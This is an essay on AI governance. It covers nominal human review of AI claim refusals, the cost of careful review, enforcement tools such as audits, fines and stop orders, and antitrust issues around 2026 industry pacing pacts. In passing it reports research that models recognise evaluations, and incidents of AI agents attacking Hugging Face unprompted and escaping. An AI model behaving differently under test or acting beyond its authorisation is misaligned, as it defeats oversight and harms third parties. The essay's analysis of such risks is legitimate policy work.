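In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, signing the refusals in batches and spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, and its software was much simpler than modern AI. But a law that required only a physician's signature would have allowed the practice ProPublica described.

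More time would not help a reviewer who doesn't understand the system or whose manager discourages disagreement. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such reviewers a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

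Courts can treat a decision as automated even if a person signed off on it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about a German agency that supplied automated credit scores to banks. The agency argued that it made no decisions, because the banks did. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a bank relied heavily on it in deciding whether to lend.

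To enforce a rule on review, a regulator needs a way to measure reviewers' attention. The share of decisions they overturn is a poor measure on its own. If Alder's physicians overturn almost none of the AI's refusals, the AI may be nearly perfect or the physicians may not be reading the cases. A better test is to slip invented cases with known mistakes into the physicians' work. Suppose the rule requires them to catch 80 per cent of such mistakes, and an inspector plants 50. Physicians who meet that standard would catch 30 or fewer less than one time in a thousand, so a result that low would be strong evidence that the review was nominal.

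### Why careful review gets more expensive

Even a company that wants careful reviewers may struggle to pay for them. The Bastani and Cachon study discussed earlier examined how an employer can reward people for checking an AI system that is usually right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) generalises their result, showing that if pay depends only on whether the final answer is correct, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

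Suppose Alder's AI is wrong in a fraction ε of cases. A physician who reads a file carefully catches a fraction *q* of the errors, and one who skims it catches none. Careful reading takes effort that the physician values at *c*. If Alder pays a bonus *b* for each correct decision, careful reading raises the expected bonus by *b*ε*q*, so the physician will do it only if

*b* ≥ *c*/(ε*q*)

Let *c* be $10 and *q* be 90 per cent, and suppose each wrongful refusal does $50,000 of harm:

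| The AI's error rate | Harm prevented per case by careful reading | Bonus needed per correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4,500 | $111 |
| 1% | $450 | $1,111 |
| 0.1% | $45 | $11,111 |

At an error rate of 1 per cent, careful reading takes $10 worth of effort and prevents $450 of harm. But a physician who skims every file still earns the bonus 99 per cent of the time, so Alder has to offer a bonus of more than $1,100 a case to make careful reading worthwhile for the physician. It cannot recover the money by lowering the salary, because the salary would have to be far below zero.

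The employer can avoid this by paying for something other than accuracy, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* then looks for better payment rules. One possibility is to pay physicians for catching planted errors. If one case in twenty contains a planted error and Alder pays $222 for each one caught, careful reading earns a physician $10 per case on average, however rarely the AI fails. Airports already do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The method works only if the planted errors resemble the ones the AI makes, and the most dangerous errors may be ones nobody has thought to plant.

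Reviewers' beliefs about the AI also matter. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge how capable an AI system is and adjust their effort based on that misjudgment. As a result, a more capable system may fail to improve what the worker and the AI achieve together.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models professionals who learn from cases in which the AI fails and get rusty on cases they leave to it. If φ is the skill gained from working on a case the AI got wrong, γ the skill lost by leaving a case to the AI, and π the AI's failure rate, people must work on at least this share of cases to keep their skill:

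*h* = γ/(φπ + γ)

If φ is ten times γ, the share is 50 per cent when the AI fails in one case in ten, 91 per cent when it fails in one in a hundred, and 99 per cent when it fails in one in a thousand. The paper's estimate for radiologists is more than nine cases in ten.

That figure assumes people learn nothing by checking an answer that turns out to be correct. *The Institutional Window* finds that even if they do learn something, a more reliable AI still requires more human work, unless a correct answer teaches them as much as a failure. But if a correct answer teaches half as much, the required share in the same example rises only from 15 to 17 per cent as the failure rate falls from one in ten to one in a thousand. A regulator would need to know how much reviewers learn from correct answers before ordering a hospital to have its radiologists read nearly everything unaided.

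These costs affect enforcement because a company that only pretends to review avoids the cost of real review. If real review becomes more expensive as AI improves, a penalty that deters pretence today may not deter it in five years.

### What legislatures have passed and proposed

The EU AI Act comes closest to defining real oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are trusting the systems too readily, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles cover knowledge and authority well, but set no minimum time for reviewing each case.

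Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

American states have chosen different targets. California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone and Washington State's law on physicians both control who decides. Colorado has moved from requiring care by the companies that use AI to requiring notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in May its governor signed a notice-based law to replace the state's 2024 AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained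 that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. Under a notice requirement, a patient learns that a machine made a decision, but nobody has to check the decision.

Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires independent audits of large AI developers. It applies to companies that build the most capable systems, so it would not affect Alder unless Alder built one.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act has the same focus. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their duties increase with size:

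- All of them must publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it.
- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation.

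A well-funded start-up with no sales would escape the audit, which covers only companies that pass both thresholds. This is odd for a rule about races, since such a company may have the most to gain from a sudden lead.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a standard for how far a developer must reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not set a pace. A developer meets the standard if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, so a very useful model could be very dangerous and still pass. Human oversight appears mainly in the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI system carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

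The FRONTIER Act is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that its sponsors introduced it on 23 July and that the House sent it to two committees. Lau and colleagues describe a Politico report that Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress begins in January unless both chambers pass it first.

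One change in the new version affects state laws such as SB 315. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that stricter state laws would survive under Trahan's November summary. A single national rule prevents companies in a race from gaining an advantage by moving to a laxer state. A federal minimum would do the same while letting states go further.

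### How an enforcer could find out

Verification lets others check whether a party is keeping a rule. No single method is enough for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification, some built into or attached to chips and others relying on people. It found that the layers could eventually back one another up, but that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the devices involved.

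**Reporting by the company.** A company knows more about its own failures than anyone else does. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on an online forum, notes that the FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier draft. Three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no actual harm. For example, a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody got hurt. Reports show only what a company noticed and was willing to admit, so a company that files none may be careful, careless or dishonest. For this layer to work, hiding an incident must be worse for the company than disclosing it.

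**Whistleblowers.** Employees can reveal what a company does not disclose. An engineer who knows that managers have switched off a safeguard can tell an inspector where to look, which the inspector might otherwise take months to find out. But an employee sees only part of the company and may misunderstand it or have a grudge, so a disclosure is usually a reason to investigate, not proof of a breach. Employees also need protection against dismissal. The draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June had a section on whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but Trahan's July summary of the FRONTIER Act does not list one.

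An outside auditor can compare a company's conduct with its published plan and test its models, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), found that the best models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Even with an honest auditor, a clean test result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

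Auditors also have a reason to please whoever pays them. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes how they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

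The FRONTIER Act would make auditors only partly independent, because it would forbid auditors and developers to have a financial interest in each other but still let a developer choose and pay its auditor. It would also require the government to revoke a licensed verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this system, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than a legislature could rewrite a testing standard. But verifiers might also compete to be lenient, so the system depends heavily on whether the government would actually revoke licences.

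An evaluator who works at the company every day can see how it uses models before release and whether managers listen to their safety staff, both of which a yearly auditor might miss. But the evaluator cannot make managers act. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, who once led responsible-AI work at Meta, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

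Evaluators can also grow too close to the company. Amodei wants a regulator for AI like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. The FAA relied partly on Boeing's own employees to certify the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation in 2020 found that some of these employees had known of problems and not told the FAA. Evaluators the company doesn't pay would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, but the company might still control what they saw.

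**Accounting for computing power.** A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about three months if they ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. A project of that size is hard to hide from someone with records of chip sales, electricity use and data centres. Such records can show that a company had the means to break a limit on training, and can sometimes show that it lacked them.

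They cannot show what a company did with its chips, whether anyone supervised the result, or whether Alder's physicians read their files. Even locating chips is difficult. Lau and colleagues report that the American government spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Chinese developers also rented restricted chips in foreign data centres, which the November export limits were meant to prevent. An inspector therefore has to know who is using a chip as well as who owns it.

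Better methods also make the records less informative over time. If Scher and colleagues are right that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which about 1,100 of the same chips could do in the same three months. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. Raising it would spare companies whose models had become relatively harmless, but without the power to lower it, officials would miss a new company that built a dangerous model with less computation.

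The layers are most useful together. Suppose incident reports have a 5 per cent chance of revealing a given breach, whistleblowers 15 per cent and auditors 20 per cent. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one layer reveals the breach is about 35 per cent. If all three depend on documents that the same manager controls, it may be little better than 20 per cent.

### When a fine is large enough

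Whether a 35 per cent chance of detection is enough depends on the penalty. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed offenders as people who compare what they gain with what they can expect to lose. If a company gains *g* by breaking a rule, pays a fine *F* if someone detects the breach, and faces a chance *p* of detection, the fine deters it when

*pF* ≥ *g*

The EU AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the cap is €1.5 billion. If the company would gain €500 million by cheating, *p* must be at least 500/1,500, or one in three, to deter it. The three layers together would be barely enough if they were independent, but the auditors alone would not.

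This assumes that the regulator imposes the maximum fine. If the company expects to pay half the maximum, the chance of detection must be two in three, and if it expects to pay less than €500 million, even certain detection will not deter it. If the regulator imposes the maximum and also takes away the gain, an offender who is caught loses €2 billion in total, and a one-in-four chance of detection is enough.

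A cap based on turnover also favours companies that have not sold much yet. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum penalty is €30 million, which cannot deter it from a breach worth €500 million.

The FRONTIER Act would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A company that committed one violation for a year would owe at most $365 million, so a $500 million gain from cheating would leave it ahead even if it were certain to be caught. Fines for several violations at once, or for a longer one, could exceed that gain.

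For rules like the one on Alder's physicians, it is easy to set a large enough fine. Suppose Alder has a turnover of $10 billion and saves $20 million by letting its physicians sign without reading. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover is $300 million, so a one-in-fifteen chance of detection is enough to cancel out the saving. Proving that the physicians were not reading is harder, and an inspector would need something like planted errors to do it. AI companies present the opposite problem, because their largest training runs are relatively easy to detect, but the reward for breaking a limit on them could be enormous.

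### When no fine is large enough

Suppose the company with a turnover of €50 billion thinks that breaking a pacing rule would give it a 5 per cent chance of a decisive lead worth €1 trillion. Its expected gain is €50 billion. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the fine would have to be €150 billion to offset that gain, which is three times the company's annual turnover. A company that cannot pay such a fine can go bankrupt, so a larger fine would not deter it any further. Courts also take years to impose large fines, and by then the company might already have secured its lead.

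A stop order, by contrast, can prevent the company from getting the lead. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders covering a model's development, internal use and release. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on new findings. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

Stop orders may prevent breaches without deterring companies from attempting them. If the company would lose the €2 billion it spent on a forbidden project when the government intervened, it would still try unless the chance of being stopped in time was above about 96 per cent. But a government that catches nine in ten such projects in time still prevents those nine breaches, whereas fining the same companies after they had finished would prevent none.

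The order has to be enforceable. A company that ignored one could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, or $450 million for a single violation lasting all 45 days of a provisional order. The company might gain more than that by ignoring the order, so officials would probably also need the power to have a data centre's electricity cut off. They would have to act in time, too. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the government could not suspend a model unless it judged the danger imminent, even if a verifier had found a serious weakness. Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies correct weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

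Licences put the burden of proof on the company. If nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, a government can withhold a licence, but if it relies on stop orders it has to let the model run. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that comes close to requiring a licence. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine certain models for 30 days, or 60 if it needed longer, and would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, developers could release the model anyway. President Trump's order of June 2026 sets up voluntary access and does not authorise compulsory licensing.

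A licence to release a model does little about a race inside companies. If the decisive advantage comes from using a powerful model internally to build the next one, a company may already have that advantage when it applies. A licence to begin a large training run would come early enough, but officials would have to judge a model that did not yet exist. The timing is simpler for an insurer like Alder, which already needs a licence to sell insurance. A state could suspend that licence if Alder's physicians stopped reading their files, and Alder would lose its business instead of a small share of its revenue.

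Personal liability threatens the people who make the decisions. When a company pays a fine, the money comes from its shareholders and the executive who broke the rule may keep his bonus, but he would have to serve a prison sentence himself. According to PolicyRisk, a person who wilfully violated an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who release unauthorised AI systems or disable safeguards.

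Prosecutors would have to prove who knew what, which is hard in a large company. They might find it easier to convict a junior engineer than the executive who set an impossible deadline, and reviewers in Elish's crumple zone would be especially at risk of conviction. Fear of prison can also make employees hide mistakes they would otherwise report. It therefore makes sense to reserve criminal penalties for deliberate breaches and to protect anyone who promptly reports an honest error.

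Personal liability used in that way could make a breach hard to organise. Suppose a company needs ten employees to cooperate in a forbidden training run. If each is 90 per cent likely to go along, the chance that all ten will is about 35 per cent. If the risk of prosecution lowers each employee's likelihood to 70 per cent, that chance falls to about 3 per cent. But if AI systems did more of the work, the company might need fewer employees, leaving fewer who could refuse or alert an inspector.

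## The 2026 pacing proposals: safety agreement or cartel

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that their industry should slow down. This was the closest anyone had come to trying Hardin's remedy on the race to automate. Within a week, some of the companies' customers sued, claiming that the companies had formed a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to compete less hard. The claim is awkward for Hardin's argument, because a well-run cartel also fits his phrase "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon," since its members agree to hold back and punish any member who doesn't.

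### From a petition to a lawsuit

By June 2026, Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause. That month, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might prevent one. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not ask their employers to slow down.

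Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such common knowledge would help in an assurance game, where a company that wants to hold back needs to know that its rivals want to as well.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei proposed three steps:

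1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The second step is a pacing agreement, and Amodei knew it might be illegal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, he wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He did not think officials had to take part. He would have preferred a law because it would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. But in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*,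 he wrote that laws take time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime.

His rivals answered the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that Amodei was right, and according to the lawsuit, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the plan, and President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax.

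Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the lawsuit in a federal court in California on 18 September, on behalf of all such subscribers in the country. They say the companies made the subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. On 8 November, The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the case as new.

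On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

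On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards are not good enough by then.

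### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Judges treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever good they might do. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which the plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The defendant can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can then argue that something less restrictive would have helped as much.

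A company that loses such a case owes its customers three times what they lost. If 50 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, the companies would owe $1.8 billion. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, which carry up to ten years in prison for an executive. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such a pact, warns that courts could see it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

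The subscribers first have to prove that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to show one. But an agreement need not be written down or even discussed. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names on it, asking them to make other cinemas charge a minimum price. The distributors mostly did so, and the Court inferred that they had agreed with one another. Amodei's essay was also an open invitation to rivals, and three responded favourably within a day. But the clearest promise in their replies was Altman's to admit evaluators, which would not delay any model. The subscribers would need evidence that the companies then slowed down because of one another.

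If they can show that, the companies will want to argue that they acted for safety. The Supreme Court rejected this kind of defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to hasty work and dangerous buildings and bridges. The Court did not deny that this could happen, but held that the Sherman Act rests on Congress's judgment that competition is good for the public, and that a defendant cannot ask judges to reconsider it. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people if they are made carelessly, and the Court thought that an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the Act.

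A later case resembles the dispute over Alder's reviewers. Insurers wanted X-rays to help them decide which treatments to pay for, and dentists in Indiana refused as a group to send them. The dentists said that an insurer relying on X-rays alone would refuse treatment that patients needed. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court ruled against the dentists, reasoning that patients and insurers were entitled to decide for themselves whether the X-rays were worth having, even if they might decide badly.

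The subscribers' complaint follows the same reasoning. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes its claim that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues instead that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects restraints that are a necessary part of a lawful joint project. Suppose the industry would produce 100 a year by racing, with a 10 per cent chance of ruin, or 95 by pacing itself, with a 2 per cent chance. Its expected output is 90 if it races and about 93 if it paces itself. The engineers could have made a similar calculation about collapsed bridges, so a court may not accept this one. Lawrence's argument is stronger if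 the disaster would end the competition as well as harm the public.

John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies made things worse for themselves by talking about going slower. In his view, they could have stressed that they were writing safety protocols together, with delayed releases as a side effect. An agreement not to release any model that fails a certain test would still let a company that passes quickly beat the others to market, while an agreement to release one model a year would not.

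### What the companies may do together

Antitrust law allows companies to do some safety research together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the members notify the government in time, anyone who sues them over the venture can recover only actual losses, not three times as much. But the Act does not cover an agreement that restricts the members' other research, except where this is needed to protect confidential information or the venture's results. It could therefore cover a joint study by OpenAI and Google of how to detect a deceptive model, but not a promise to delay their own next models.

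The companies may also ask for a law together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not stop competitors from jointly lobbying the government, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. The railroads in that case had campaigned for laws against long-distance trucking. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the subscribers trace the companies' coordination to the employees' statement in July. Since its signatories asked the government to act, the companies have a good argument that the statement was protected lobbying.

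The protection ends when companies use the restraint itself to pressure the government. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people accused of crimes, refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court held that the lawyers could lobby for higher pay but could not jointly withhold their services to get it. By the same reasoning, AI companies may jointly ask Congress for a pacing law but may not agree to hold back new models until Congress passes one.

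An official's approval would not make such an agreement legal either. In the 1930s, large oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support the price, and later argued that federal officials had known about it and approved. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) because Congress had not authorised the officials to grant immunity. The known terms of the White House accord do not limit how much AI anyone develops, and the accord would not give companies immunity if they agreed to go further.

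This makes Amodei's "narrow waiver" harder to obtain than it sounds. The Justice Department can say it does not intend to sue over a particular plan, but only Congress can stop subscribers from suing. Congress did this for workers when it began exempting labour unions from antitrust law in 1914. Without that exemption, Mill's factory workers could have broken the Sherman Act by agreeing to stop after nine hours. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

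### Whether a company can slow down alone

The companies' best argument is that none of them can do enough alone. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes Benton as saying that a company that stops is replaced by less conscientious ones, but that continuing risks taking part in enormous harm.

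The companies' own pauses show that they can slow down alone for a while, but they may be unable to do so for long. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's six-week delay is between 6 and 12 per cent of that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says that Anthropic is ahead, which may also explain why it can accept the delay, since a company with a three-month lead can wait six weeks and still be first.

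Amodei also weakens the claim himself by arguing that a careful company can draw the others into what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to join. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition sometimes makes companies safer, and a pact that reduced competition could remove this pressure along with the pressure to hurry. He would answer that the race to the bottom is also real. Recruits can reward a company for a good safety practice, but they are less likely to reward it for falling a year behind.

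The subscribers agree that AI development should slow down for safety, but they object to a pact as a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They argue that a company that thinks its next model is dangerous should hold it back whatever its rivals do, and should pay for the harm if it doesn't. In their view, a pact gives the company an excuse to wait for the others and stops customers from comparing companies to see which are careful.

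European carmakers provide the best evidence that an agreement on safety can turn into a promise to do no more than the minimum. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had lawfully met for years to discuss technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. They also agreed not to clean it any better than the law required, although they could have. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million and spared Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns in Clubic that AI companies could face similar charges if they agreed not to adopt safety measures.

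Zuckerberg argues that companies already have strong reasons to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. This is true of dangers that customers can see and that fall on them, but a court would have to make the company pay for an attack on strangers' computers. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a fifth of it, so even a perfect court would leave it with too little reason to be careful. If a catastrophe destroyed the courts, they could not make the company compensate anyone. Zuckerberg's argument therefore works badly for the dangers that led Amodei to propose the pact, though it works well for ordinary defects.

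### Rules that keep rivals out

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). He said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel.

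The classic statement of this suspicion is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Crowe had described agencies that begin by serving the public and are gradually captured by the companies they regulate. Stigler thought that industries usually want the regulation from the start and design it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares and had not allowed a single new major airline to start since its creation in 1938. Trump responded to Amodei's plan by asking when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* suggests that Stigler had already answered that question.

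A safety rule can keep rivals out even if nobody intends it to, because some of the expense is the same for large and small companies. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year. That is 0.4 per cent of annual sales for a company that sells $50 billion a year, but four times the annual sales of one that sells $50 million. A law that required every company to fund evaluation on that scale would leave only the largest in business.

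Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small companies, as the FRONTIER Act's thresholds would do. But a company would then face the full requirements just as it began to threaten the leaders. This is reasonable if the requirements exist because its models have become dangerous, but if they mostly reflect what the leading companies already do, they protect those companies from competition. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps to set a safety threshold can also influence whether a competitor's model passes it.

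Makers of an ordinary product have used a safety code to keep out a competing one. A private fire-safety association writes the National Electrical Code, which American states and cities often adopt as law. In 1980 the association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390. The plan could work partly because there were honest concerns about toxic fumes from burning plastic. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the leading steel-pipe maker could not claim the protection given to lobbying, because it had manipulated a private body in which it had an economic stake.

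One of the five principles in Amodei's November plan would burden the leading company most. A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a follower could use that time to catch up. The September plan is easier to criticise on this point, because Amodei wrote in it that a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that leaves every company in its place appeals to all of them for the same reason that dividing up a market does.

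American aviation suggests how to tell rules that protect incumbents from rules that protect the public. In 1978 Congress began to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of routes and fares, and the board closed a few years later. New airlines started and fares fell. The FAA kept its power to ground unsafe aircraft, and flying continued to get safer. The FAA has had problems with industry capture, as the 737 MAX showed, but safety inspections did not require a limit on the number of airlines.

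### Talks without an exemption

Critics from both parties think the companies can talk about safety under existing law. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said the law already deals with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, also under Biden, said genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the division now, offered a meeting to any leading AI company with a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse and instead propose structured safety talks until Washington has leaders who will act.

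The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidance of this kind in 2014, when they said that companies could normally tell one another about threats to their computer systems, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. A similar statement on AI would let OpenAI explain to its rivals how its agents escaped. The agencies have been slow to provide one. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, though according to Mondaq the Justice Department was considering new guidance in the autumn.

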